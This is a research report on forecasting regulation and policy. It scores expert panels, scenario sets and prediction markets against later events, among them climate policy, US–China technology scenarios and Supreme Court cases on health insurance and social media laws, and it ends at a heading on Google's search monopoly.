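Performance weighting also needs at least one good expert. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the weighted forecasts scored 54% higher than the equally weighted ones when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, but only 14% higher when it was below. Performance weighting may therefore help less in legal forecasting, where scholars and practising lawyers have often predicted court cases poorly.

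### From volcanoes to laws

The 49 studies cover subjects such as volcanoes, ice sheets, gas pipes, airport safety and a skin disease of sheep. A few are closer to politics, including those on terrorism, political violence and food prices after Brexit. The stated subject is never whether a law or rule will be adopted, so the case for using performance weights to forecast regulation rests on analogy with other subjects.

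Test questions are harder to write about laws than about engineering. Engineering questions can use measurements that nobody has published yet, but many policy experts will remember how long a famous rule took. Obscure rules avoid this problem, but knowing how long pesticide rules took may be a poor guide to how well someone judges AI rules.

A law may also never pass, so its date may have no 95th percentile. Analysts can instead ask for the chance that the event happens by some distant date, and then for its timing if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that regularly answers questions about AI. One question was about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of this by 2050, and a 50% chance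 that it would come by 2035 if it happened at all. Together these imply roughly a 31% chance by 2035.

### Climate policy forecasts against results

The Inevitable Policy Response is one of the largest attempts to forecast regulation with experts. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, commissioned it in 2018 to help investors prepare for climate laws. For the 2021 edition, the team surveyed more than 200 specialists in national climate policy, reviewed recent laws and published what it called a "high-conviction" forecast (Inevitable Policy Response, 2021). Most entries gave a policy and a date but no probability.

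Enough time has passed to check several of them.

| Forecast in 2021 | Result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| The US, India and Australia announce net-zero targets by 2023 | All three had done so by the end of 2021 |
| Charges on the carbon in imports become a more common policy option | The EU's charge took effect in January 2026 |
| The US announces a national carbon price by 2025 | It had none |
| Indian policy has already ended investment in new coal power | 21.6 gigawatts of coal plants entered construction in the first half of 2026 |
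| China stops building new coal plants after 2025 | 25.4 gigawatts entered construction in the first half of 2026 |
| The US ends coal power by 2030 | Unsettled, but 59% of the closures due in 2025 did not happen |

The carbon price results come from Resources' *Without a Carbon Price, the United States Is an Island Alone* (2026), the construction figures from Hummer (2026), in *New data insights*, and the closures from Beyond Coal's *Boom and Bust* (2026). The forecast for India looked much better until recently, but construction starts in the first half of 2026 equalled those of the previous seven full years combined.

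The team also forecast that all major economies would have carbon pricing for power and industry by 2030. That forecast may prove largely right outside the United States. The World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026) reports that every large middle-income economy now has a carbon price or plans one.

The experts predicted the general direction of policy better than they predicted particular laws in particular countries. The project's leader wrote that none of the 200 experts doubted that more forceful action was coming (Fulton 2021). A panel that agrees so completely is unlikely to give much weight to a reversal, and the single-date forecasts left no way to express that possibility. If "high conviction" meant 90%, the forecast of an American carbon price had a Brier score of 1.62, close to the worst possible score of 2.

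The project's own assessments were more favourable. In one quarter it tracked 117 policy announcements around the world and judged 89 of them credible. Of these, 68 supported its forecast and 20 were more ambitious, according to ThePrint. But counting announcements is a weak test because it misses forecast laws that never arrive, such as the American carbon price.

Inevitable Policy Response's *2026 Transition Forecast* (2026) acknowledges that 2025 did not bring the policy tightening the team had predicted, and points to the American election. It also says that the overwhelming majority of policies the team tracked outside the United States matched its forecast.

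The 2026 edition drew on 375 experts and covered 19 countries. Experts estimated when each country would reach targets such as 90% clean power, and the team placed the median answer in a five-year band. The bands only round the median and don't show the range of uncertainty. A country in the 2050–2054 band might have experts who all said 2052, or a panel split between 2040 and 2065. The team also removed answers that failed a plausibility check. Because the check partly compared each answer with those of other experts, it may have removed some of the disagreement.

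Cooke and colleagues advise against measuring uncertainty by sending questionnaires to large groups of experts, and they distinguish such surveys sharply from structured elicitation. The project could move closer to structured elicitation by asking each expert for three dates instead of one and scoring the short-term answers before the next survey.

### The panel of AI experts

LEAP asks for probabilities, so its forecasts are easier to score. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, its members forecast when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of such a restriction by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. A company can read these dates like Cooke's percentiles and see that an early restriction and a long delay are both quite possible.

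Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred all foreign nationals from accessing two leading AI models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a restriction because the company had already released the models, so the question stayed open. Other governments may also restrict models after release, and anyone planning from the 2030 median would need to estimate that possibility separately.

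A median also hides differences between experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel had more trouble with a question about ready-made scenarios. In 2025 the researchers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030.

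The share of votes that experts expect a scenario to receive can differ from the probability they assign to it. If every expert were certain that progress would be moderate but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, the average answer would be 23%, although no expert thought there was any chance of rapid progress.

According to a discussion of titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the LEAP team corrected its wording but said that the main findings still stood. The team had wanted a question it could score, and because no official statistic will show whether progress was "rapid", it used a future vote to settle the answer. titotal thought that many respondents had probably misread the long question, and recommended asking directly for the probability and adding separate, scorable questions. If respondents did answer with probabilities by mistake, the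 23% may be close to what the researchers reported.

### Asking for a range or rating a scenario

An analyst can turn ranges into probabilities for any set of scenarios, but cannot recover the ranges from scenario ratings. In the AI rule example, the experts' percentiles already give the chances of fast, medium or slow adoption.

| Time until the final rule | Expert A | Expert B | Equal weights | Cooke's weights |
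|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 3% | 95% | 49% | 13% |
| 12 to 36 months | 62% | 3% | 32% | 55% |
| More than 36 months | 35% | 2% | 19% | 31% |

If the company later needs the chance of adoption within 18 months, the analyst can calculate it from the same answers. If the experts had only rated three scenarios, the analyst would have to ask them again. The ratings would also depend on how many scenarios the company had offered, as in the experiments on categories. And if the company had asked only whether each scenario was plausible, both experts might have said yes to all three, hiding almost all of their disagreement.

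A range is also limited to one quantity at a time, so "30 months" does not show whether the final rule will be strict or weak. To cover both strictness and timing, the analyst has to ask for the probability of each version of the rule, and then for the timing of each.

Scenarios are more useful as conditions for forecasts. The median expert in LEAP expected Americans' reported cybercrime losses in 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. A company could similarly ask experts how soon Congress would act with and without a major AI accident. To combine the answers into one forecast, it would also need the probability of an accident.

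To compare scenario planning, elicitation and tournaments fairly, researchers could give the same regulatory questions to three randomly assigned groups, one for each method, and ask each group for probabilities over the same outcomes and dates, including "never". The scenario group would write its stories first, the elicitation group would answer test questions and discuss its estimates, and the tournament group would update its forecasts as news arrived. They would have to compare forecasts made on the same day, because a tournament forecast made a week before a vote would otherwise beat a panel's estimate from the year before.

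## Published scenario sets checked against events, and attempts to add probabilities

Readers can compare a scenario set with events once the year it describes has passed. Few sets on technology policy can be scored, because most authors give no probabilities and describe their futures vaguely. Foretell, a forecasting programme at CSET that later moved to RAND, came closer than most to producing a set that could be. In 2020 its staff wrote three scenarios for technology and security in 2025 and asked the public to forecast measurable signs of each.

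### Foretell's three worlds

The scenarios came from a grid of two questions: whether tension between the United States and China would rise or fall, and whether the American AI industry would boom or decline.

| | Tension rises | Tension falls |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry booms | Tense Economic-Security Balance | Virtually Integrated |
| AI industry declines | Domestic & Securitized | Left out |

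*Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) describes each world in a paragraph. In Domestic & Securitized, the economy never recovers from the pandemic, the two countries almost completely stop trading, and AI research depends more on defence money. In Virtually Integrated, relations improve and technology companies hire remote workers worldwide. In Tense Economic-Security Balance, the industry flourishes while the rivalry deepens, and Americans argue about how far to restrict trade, hiring and research on security grounds.

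CSET left out the fourth world after experts advised that it was unlikely. Aiken and Page thought its most probable cause was an "AI winter", a slump in the field, which would make AI less important to policymakers anyway. CSET wanted to know which of the other three was most likely. A policy that works in every world costs more than one designed for a single world, and there is less need for it as one world becomes more probable. Forecasters cannot be scored on whether "tensions" have risen, so the staff broke each world into predictors, trends that would come before it, and chose measures for each. The measures of tension included trade, visas for Chinese nationals, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. About 1,000 people, mainly graduate students, had registered to forecast these measures.

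### Trend departure

A fall in trade with China might only continue an old trend, so CSET compared each forecast with a projection from past data. It divided the gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, the range in which the past data suggest the figure should fall. This puts steady and erratic measures on the same scale:

trend departure = (value − projection) / width of the interval

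For trade in goods between the two countries in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd forecast $510 billion, which was 0.8 interval widths below the projection. The result was $560 billion, or 0.5 widths below the projection. The crowd missed by 0.3 widths and the projection by 0.5, so CSET counted this as a win for the crowd.

A forecast of no change would have been more accurate than both. Trade in 2019 had also been $560 billion, according to CSET, so that forecast would have been almost exactly right. The projection was easy to beat because it assumed that trade would recover most of what it had lost in 2019.

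CSET scored the first 16 measures to settle. The crowd beat the projection on eight, lost on three and tied on five. Its average error was 0.34, against about 0.56 for the projection. If the two methods were equally good, the crowd would win at least eight of the 11 untied measures about 11% of the time. CSET also warned that some questions had stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters could have seen early data. CSET published another version of the results, in which the crowd had nine wins, two losses and five ties. The versions differ on whether defence spending on AI contracts was above or below the projection, so the result for a measure can depend on which data the scorer uses.

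The larger difficulty is inferring the worlds from the measures. The table shows the departures the crowd expected in October 2020. A plus means that an increase in a measure counts towards a world, and a minus means that it counts against it. CSET did not calculate the averages in the last two rows.

| Predictor | Expected departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
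|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tension | 0.6 | + | − | + |
| Defence investment in AI research | 0.2 | + | − | + |
| Commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | − | + | + |
| Skilled migration | −0.3 | − | + | Not used |
| Remote technology work | 5.2 | − | + | Not used |
| Average | | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Average without remote work | | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The plain average favours Virtually Integrated, because the pandemic had pushed remote work far from its earlier trend. CSET read the same figures as a close contest between the two tense worlds, with mild evidence for Tense Economic-Security Balance. It declined to calculate a total for each world because it said this would magnify errors in the choice and weighting of measures. That was sensible, but it means the crowd's forecasts were never converted into probabilities for the worlds. A departure of 0.6 measures surprise, and there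 is no formula for turning it into a probability.

### What 2025 brought

The world that CSET's figures slightly favoured is the one that fits best.

| Predictor | What happened | World it supports |
|---|---|---|
| US–China tension | The American goods deficit with China fell nearly 32% in 2025 as trade dropped in both directions | Either tense world |
| Defence investment in AI | Defence Department AI contracts rose from 254 in 2022 to 657 in 2024 and 1,319 in 2026 | Either tense world |
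| Commercial investment in AI | American companies imported more chips and other technology to support massive investment in AI | Tense Economic-Security Balance or Virtually Integrated |
| International supply chains | Total American goods imports rose nearly 5%, while imports from China fell 30% | None clearly |

The trade figures come from WTOP's *U.S. trade deficit slipped to $901 billion last year amid Trump tariffs* (2026), Black Belt News Network's *The US trade deficit in goods widened in 2025*, and S&P Global. The contract counts come from Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*.

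Foretell's measure, total trade, can be estimated from the deficit and exports. The deficit with China was $202 billion. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Exports to China in 2025 Lowest Since 2019* reports that exports to China were $90.9 billion in the first 11 months and on track for less than $110 billion for the year. Imports equal exports plus the deficit, so total trade was between about $385 billion and $420 billion, at least a quarter below the 2020 figure. This is a steep fall, but not the "nearly complete economic decoupling" in the Domestic & Securitized scenario.

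The details match events less closely. In Tense Economic-Security Balance, the technology industry resists security restrictions more and more boldly, and its relations with the Defense Department worsen. Instead, the department's AI contracts grew very quickly. By 2026 their potential value was $90.7 billion, or 98.9% of the federal total, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. Companies can sell to a customer they disagree with, so the contracts do not rule out the predicted tension, but they are hard to reconcile with "deep divisions".

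In 2025 the two governments raised tariffs on each other above 100% and then agreed to a truce, so the tension did not rise steadily either. The grid included only rising or falling tension, although Foretell had listed a trade truce among its measures.

The measures also gave a misleading signal along the way. In 2021 Foretell asked forecasters to assign probabilities to five ranges for the value of U.S. trade with China in 2022. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China be in 2022* (2021) records a result between $650 billion and $775 billion, which the crowd had given a 30% chance. The crowd's Brier score was 0.81, slightly worse than the 0.80 for giving each range 20%. Trade set a record that year, which an analyst following the plan would have counted as a sign of falling tension. But in October 2022 the United States imposed its first package of controls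 on China's access to advanced chips, as Creemers recounts in *What does the US-China rivalry mean for the semiconductor industry*.

The visa measure conflicted with the other measure of the same predictor. Chinese nationals received less than 3% of O visas, which are for people of extraordinary ability and their assistants and families, in the year to September 2022. The crowd had given this a 32% chance, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of O visas will go to Chinese nationals* (2021). Pandemic travel limits could also explain the low share, and the other measure had causes unrelated to tension too.

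Overall, the exercise placed 2025 in the right box of the grid. A random pick among three boxes would be right a third of the time, so one correct choice is weak evidence that the method works.

Some of Foretell's questions were about regulation. Before the 2020 election, it asked whether the next administration would bring an antitrust case against Amazon, Facebook or Apple. The crowd gave this a 60% chance if Joe Biden won and 67% if Donald Trump did, according to CSET's *Forecasting the Election's Effect on American Opinion of China*. Biden won, and his administration sued Amazon in 2023 and Apple in 2024, so the 60% forecast received a Brier score of 0.32. The 67% forecast cannot be scored because Trump lost, so this case cannot show whether the crowd was right that the election would affect the chance of a lawsuit.

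### Chip controls and the problem of vague scenarios

In December 2020 CSET published a second grid, this one about the rules themselves. It covered whether the United States and its allies would tighten export controls on chips for China, and whether they would tighten those on chipmaking machines.

| | No stricter controls on machines | Stricter controls on machines |
|---|---|---|
| No stricter controls on chips | China imports chips while building its own industry | China stays dependent on foreign chips |
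| Stricter controls on chips | China builds up its own production | China loses access to advanced chips |

The American controls of October 2022 covered both advanced chips and chipmaking machines, so the bottom-right scenario came closest. A company that had read it would have had almost two years to consider how such rules might affect its business. But CSET gave the four scenarios no probabilities, so nobody can score them as a forecast.

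The scenario was less accurate about the consequences of the rules. It described lasting harm to American and allied chip companies and slower innovation throughout the industry. Instead, demand from AI companies grew so fast that American purchases of chips from Taiwan helped push the US goods deficit to a record in 2025. The grid varied only two policies, so it did not allow for a surge in demand from another cause. A forecaster scoring the scenario would have to decide whether getting the policy right and its consequences wrong counts as a success, a failure or a partial success.

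*Cybersecurity Futures 2020*, which the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2016, is even harder to score. One of its five scenarios describes a collapse in the value of internet companies that depend on advertising. This did not happen. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had combined revenue of $631 billion in the second half of 2020, according to CSET. In another scenario, people have grown used to expecting criminals to steal and expose their personal data. Many people in 2020 probably did feel that way, but many already did in 2016, and the scenario doesn't specify what share of the population would have to feel that way for it to be true.

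When a scenario is worded vaguely, readers can disagree about whether events matched it. Both of Aiken and Page's tense worlds include "conflicts in the South China Sea". Chinese coast guard ships have since used water cannon against Philippine vessels, which may or may not count as conflicts. Foretell's corresponding question avoided this ambiguity because its criteria required a weapon fired with lethal intent and excluded water cannon, rubber bullets and ramming.

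The sea conflicts appear in both tense scenarios, so they cannot help anyone tell the two apart. The details that made Tense Economic-Security Balance distinctive were often the hardest to measure. Three of its eight predictors had no measure, including growing arguments over open research and skilled migration, and Foretell asked readers for suggestions.

A fairer method is to list each scenario's claims when the scenarios are published, write resolution criteria for them, and give each claim a probability under each scenario. This lets scorers drop any claim that is equally likely under all of them. Scorers who write the criteria after the events already know the result and may choose definitions that fit it.

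### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate researchers have argued about scenario probabilities for longer than technology forecasters have. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The scenarios assumed different paths for population, wealth and technology but no new climate policies. The IPCC declined to say which were more likely.

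The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that officials needed to know how likely dangerous warming was, and that a range of outcomes without probabilities did not show this. If the experts gave no probabilities, he argued, readers would supply their own, with less knowledge. Some might treat every scenario as equally likely, although the number of scenarios of each kind reflected the authors' choices rather than how likely each kind was.

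Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that year. They argued that researchers in the natural sciences can estimate probabilities from repeated measurements, but nobody can rerun the twenty-first century. Emissions depend on choices that people have not yet made, including their responses to climate forecasts. They concluded that assigning probabilities based on expert judgment would present opinion as science and hide how uncertain the future is.

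Later events supported Schneider's prediction about readers. Around 2010 researchers prepared four new pathways for climate models and named them after the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. The highest, RCP8.5, combined rapid population growth with slow technical progress and a huge increase in coal use. It was near the top of the published range for a world without climate policy. The researchers assigned no probabilities to the pathways, and many studies later presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing more.

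RCP8.5 was easily mistaken for "business as usual" because the other three pathways had lower emissions, which made it look like the natural contrast to a world with climate policy. Modellers also used it because strong warming is easier to distinguish from random variation in a model. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the label was misleading, since coal use was not growing as the pathway assumed, and asked for scenarios with likelihoods. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway that year because total emissions since 2005 had followed it closely. The two sides were partly answering different questions, as a pathway can match the past 15 years and still be unlikely for the next 80. In its 2021 report, the IPCC considered such high emissions unlikely.

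Schneider was right that people assume probabilities when none are published, but probabilities published in 2000 would not necessarily have been good. Experts in 2000 might have given too little weight to cheap solar power and new climate laws, which later changed the outlook. Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about human choices applies even more strongly to regulation, where the event being forecast is itself a choice. Still, a warning such as "near the top of the published range" might have prevented much of the confusion without requiring an exact probability.

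### Question clusters

In October 2020, the same month CSET published its trend departures, Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a general way to combine scenarios and forecasts in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). They argue that scenarios are too broad to guide a decision and forecasts too narrow. Forecasters also do little better than random guessing on events three to five years away. Scoblic and Tetlock propose writing scenarios for the distant future, then finding a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would show which scenario is coming closer. Foretell's approach was a simplified version of an earlier proposal by Tetlock.

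Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, called triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Signs of a triumphant China would include control of Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and economic growth above 10% in 2023. China did not take the island, and its economy grew by about 5% in 2023. Neither result is strong evidence against the triumphant scenario, because both events were unlikely even under it.

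The more an event's probability differs between scenarios, the more its outcome helps tell them apart. Suppose a company gives a broad federal AI law a 20% chance of passing by 2030 and watches whether a Senate committee approves an AI bill this year. It puts the chance of approval at 60% if the law will pass by 2030 and 15% if it won't. The overall chance of approval is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 15% = 24%.

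- If the committee approves a bill, the chance of a law rises to 12/24, or 50%.
- If it does not, the chance falls to 8/76, or about 11%.

Forecasts of the committee's decision are useful before the committee decides. Suppose news about the committee raises the chance of approval from 24% to 40%. If the news affects the law only through the committee, the chance of a law rises from 20% to about 26%. Scoblic and Tetlock consider this early warning the main advantage of forecasts over traditional lists of warning signs, which analysts can use only after something has happened.

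They also expect clusters to reduce bias. Precise questions leave forecasters less room to see what they expect, and a varied set keeps one dramatic event from determining the forecast. Variety also matters when updating the probabilities. If a House committee with the same 60% and 15% chances also approved a bill, the company might raise its forecast from 50% to 80%. But if both committees were reacting to the same scandal, the second approval would add little, and 80% would be far too high.

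The 60% and the 15% are the weak point because they are conditional judgments about a rare event, and no tournament score shows whether the people who made them are good at such judgments. Clusters therefore replace one hard estimate, the chance of a distant scenario, with several easier ones and a few that are still hard.

In 2021 the forecasting journal *Foresight* printed six commentaries on the article. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) report that several doubted the methods could be combined under deep uncertainty, because some kinds of uncertainty may have no probabilities. This objection is stronger for the 2050 scenarios than for the short-term questions, which people can forecast and score whatever they believe about 2050.

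### Integrated strategic forecasting

In 2026, researchers at RAND and Metaculus set out a fuller, five-step procedure, which they call integrated strategic forecasting and describe as exploratory.

1. Managers and the people who will use the results agree on the topic, goals and timetable.
2. Experts write scenarios and break them down into drivers, smaller drivers and signals. The team turns the signals into questions with clear resolution criteria and keeps those with the most value for the decision.
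3. The team arranges the questions on a map that connects each one to its signal and driver.
4. Forecasters answer the questions, and the team feeds their probabilities and reasons back into the scenarios. A surprising answer prompts it to check its assumptions.
5. The team briefs decision-makers on the trends and repeats the process in time with their planning.

The second step improves on Foretell, which chose measures for how well they represented a trend. If the company in the earlier example would begin preparing for a law once its chance passed 30%, the Senate committee question belongs on the map because its answer could change the company's plans. A question that could move the chance only from 20% to 22% would not change those plans, so it does not belong there. The fourth step is less precise, since feeding a probability "back into" a scenario could mean using the formula above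 or rewriting a paragraph. To make its forecast checkable, a team would have to record its probability for each scenario before and after every update.

Other groups have tried parts of this approach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project with Metaculus that began with worst-case scenarios for AI and nuclear weapons, identified the trends that would have to combine to cause them, and wrote questions about each trend. Starting from worst cases suits a search for dangers, but the questions may provide little information about more ordinary futures.

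CSET tested a version on the policy debate about future relations between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley. It interviewed and surveyed 17 experts and policymakers and divided them into those who expected relations to improve over five years and those who did not. Both groups and nearly 400 members of the public then forecast measurable parts of the question. The two groups' forecasts differed significantly on three measures: public confidence in the military, the revenue of big technology companies, and the value of those companies' defence contracts. The public agreed with the less hopeful group on all three.

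The exercise also revealed a disagreement about whether a stronger technology sector would improve relations. Nearly half of the hopeful group thought it would, and nobody in the other group did. Forecasts and more revenue data would not settle this disagreement, which is useful to know before a meeting. CSET called the study, which had 17 participants, a proof of concept. It was not designed to show whether the exercise made anyone's judgment about the relationship more accurate.

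Researchers have tested only parts of the combined methods, such as crowds' answers to short-term questions. No known study has compared people using question clusters with people using scenarios alone and scored both groups on which scenario came about. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) recommend adding forecasting to scenario planning and other methods that American intelligence analysts already use, but their paper does not report a trial.

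Decision-makers may also ignore the results. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study that found policymakers had essentially disregarded the forecasts from two government efforts. Linking forecasting questions to scenarios might help, since a change in one probability means little to an official who doesn't know which scenario it makes more likely.

Cost used to be another obstacle, because a useful map may need dozens of questions and constant updates. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November 2026 AI systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. A company could therefore now update a large cluster every day. Alexander's list of remaining challenges begins with conditional forecasts, which connect a cluster to its scenarios. An example is estimating how an election result would change the chance of a market crash.

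## Case studies of mixed outcomes

Researchers who scored forecasts of court rulings and new laws usually had only yes-or-no answers, so their records contain little information about what people expected when the result fell in between. Individual cases can provide some of that information, because lawyers, journalists and traders often publish lists of possible results and sometimes put odds on them. Five well-documented cases ended between the main possibilities: a health insurance ruling, a dispute over social media laws, the penalties for Google's search monopoly, the American law on TikTok and the EU's rules for high-risk AI.

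A forecast can go wrong in three ways when the outcome is mixed. The forecaster may leave that outcome off the list of scenarios, or list it but give it too little probability. The question's rules may also count it as a plain yes or no, so the forecast doesn't show how likely the forecaster thought the mixed outcome was. Adding a scenario helps only when the outcome was missing from the list.

### Health insurance in 2012

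The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty, a rule known as the individual mandate. It also required states to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to many more people. States that refused could lose their existing federal Medicaid funding. Opponents challenged both requirements.

On 28 June 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not impose the Affordable Care Act's health insurance mandate under its power to regulate commerce but could impose it as a tax. It also ruled that Congress could not threaten to withhold existing Medicaid funding from states that refused to expand the program. The Court upheld the mandate 5–4, and seven justices found the Medicaid threat unconstitutional, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*. The case was not about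 technology, but few rulings have such a full record of published odds.

| Forecaster | When | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 56 former Supreme Court clerks and lawyers who had argued there | Early June | Mandate unconstitutional: 57%. Medicaid expansion unconstitutional: 22% |
| Ken Klukowski, a lawyer who had filed briefs in the case | 13 June | Mandate struck down: about 80%. Medicaid expansion struck down: 30% at most |
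| Ian Millhiser, a policy analyst | Mid-June | Whole law upheld: 40%. Mandate and two linked insurance rules struck down: 40%. Something else: 20% |
| Ana Gupte, a stock analyst | After the March hearings | Mandate and linked rules struck down: 50%. Whole law upheld: 15%. Whole law struck down: 15% |
| Traders on Intrade, a prediction market | Just before the ruling | Mandate unconstitutional: about 70% |

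The odds come from Purple Strategies' *Affordable Care Act Survey* (2012), Klukowski's *The Supreme Court and Obamacare* (2012), The Washington Times (2012), KFF Health News' *These Health Law Bets Aren't A Figure Of Speech*, and HuffPost's *Can we all agree now that there's not so much wisdom* (2012).

Intrade's contract on the Affordable Care Act is the best-known failure here, though its outcome was not mixed. According to Scientific American's *Care to Wager on the Supreme Court's ACA Ruling*, the contract paid out if the Court ruled the mandate unconstitutional by the end of 2012. Traders put the probability at 70%, but the Court upheld the mandate. Their forecast earned a Brier score of 0.98, compared with 0.5 for a 50% forecast. As with the tariff contracts, one result cannot show whether the estimate was bad or just unlucky.

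In the week of the decision, The Week's *5 possible outcomes of the Supreme Court's ObamaCare decision* listed upholding the whole law, striking down the mandate alone, striking down the mandate with other provisions, striking down the whole law, and a "wild card" that covered postponing the case or sending part of it back. It omitted the actual outcome, in which the Court upheld the mandate but ruled against the Medicaid expansion. The New Republic's *A Primer on Possible Obamacare Decisions (Updated)* did include a warning that its list was incomplete.

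Millhiser's 20% for "something else" covered the result. The forecast's Brier score over the three outcomes was 0.96, better than the 1.5 for an even split between the two main outcomes. But a state health department could not have learned from "something else" that it might soon be free to refuse the expansion.

One of Klukowski's eight scenarios matched the result: the mandate survives, the Medicaid expansion falls and the rest of the law stays. Klukowski remarked that nobody was discussing it and called its odds slim. The stated percentages left almost no probability for it, since the 80% chance that the mandate would fall and the 20% chance that it would survive with Justice Kennedy writing separately already added up to 100%.

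The reason was that Klukowski thought only the five conservative justices might strike down the Medicaid expansion, and found it hard to imagine them staying together on Medicaid but not on the mandate. But two liberal justices, Breyer and Kagan, joined them on Medicaid, and Chief Justice Roberts, not Kennedy, cast the deciding vote for the mandate. A longer list of scenarios would not have corrected this mistake. Klukowski also named Congress's taxing power among the legal issues, but neither scenario for upholding the whole law relied on it.

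The Purple Strategies survey asked 56 experts for the odds on each part of the case separately, but not on combinations. If the two questions were unrelated, their answers imply a 9% chance (43% × 22%) that the mandate would survive and the Medicaid expansion would not. Without that assumption, the answers are consistent with anything from 0% to 22%. Klukowski's reasoning about votes suggests a figure below 9%. One expert's comment suggests a higher one, because if the Court struck down the whole law over the mandate, it might never reach the Medicaid question, so a Medicaid ruling was more likely if the mandate survived.

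The outcomes a forecast should list also depend on its readers. Gupte covered health insurers, whose main fear was losing the mandate while still having to accept every customer at a uniform price. Separate odds for the mandate and those rules suited Gupte's clients, but a state budget office needed odds on the Medicaid expansion. In 2025, 13 years after the ruling, ten states still had not expanded the programme.

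The mandate returned to the Court after Congress cut the penalty to zero, which allowed opponents to argue that the mandate could no longer be a tax. Metaculus' *Will the Supreme Court of the US uphold the lower court's ruling* (2020) shows a 53% forecast that the justices would uphold a decision against the mandate. In June 2021 they held that the challengers had no right to sue and left the constitutional question unanswered, and the Metaculus question resolved as "No".

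### Social media laws sent back

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that restrict how large social media companies remove or demote users' posts. Two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the laws violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. On 1 July 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court unanimously sent both cases back because neither appeals court had properly analysed the challenges, according to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains that the lower courts had to consider the full range of situations the laws covered.

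In Good Judgment Open's *In NetChoice, LLC v. Paxton, will the Supreme Court rule*, 284 people forecast whether the Court would find that Texas's ban on removing posts for their viewpoint complied with the First Amendment. The final forecast was 36% for yes. The Court did not address the issue, so the question closed as "No" under its rules, which had no separate outcome for this result.

The 64% for "No" therefore covered both a defeat for Texas and no decision at all. A platform's lawyer who read it as the chance of winning would have overestimated that chance by an unknown amount. The same thing happened that year with Good Judgment Open's questions on *Murthy v. Missouri* and *Lindke v. Freed*.

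| Question for forecasters | Final "yes" | What the Court did | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Texas's ban on viewpoint-based removal comply with the First Amendment? | 36% | Sent the case back | 0.26 |
| Did federal officials violate the First Amendment in their dealings over content moderation? | 10% | Held that the challengers had no right to sue | 0.02 |
| Did a city manager violate a resident's rights by blocking him on Facebook? | 16% | Set out a new test and sent the case back | 0.05 |

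All three questions resolved as "No", although the Court had not decided any of the underlying issues. The scores look good because "no ruling in favour" was a safe prediction, but they do not show whether the forecasters expected an unfavourable ruling or expected the Court to avoid the issue.

Forecasters had reasons to consider that the justices might avoid the main question in the Florida and Texas cases. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, quoted a speaker at the hearing who was "a little bit nervous" that the justices had little briefing on a "sprawling statute". The Florida case had already produced partial results. According to a 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, the legislation created three statutes, the first judge blocked two of them, and the appeals court agreed only in part.

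People still disagree about how mixed the Supreme Court's ruling was. NetChoice, the trade group that brought the cases, says that the Court accepted its core arguments. CCIA, its partner in the lawsuits, says in *Litigation to Protect Online Speech* that the Texas law probably violates the First Amendment under the ruling. Much of the majority's reasoning supports the companies, but neither side won a final judgment. Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* praises the justices for avoiding two extreme approaches, which are roughly the two that a planner would have used as scenarios.

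Both cases continued for years. In Texas, the two sides were still filing briefs in August 2025 about what the law covers. In Florida, a judge refused in June 2026 to rule for either side without a trial and sent the case to a bench trial in September (Atkins, 2026, *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial*). Throughout, platforms would have found it more useful to ask when they would have to comply than who was right.

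### Google's search monopoly

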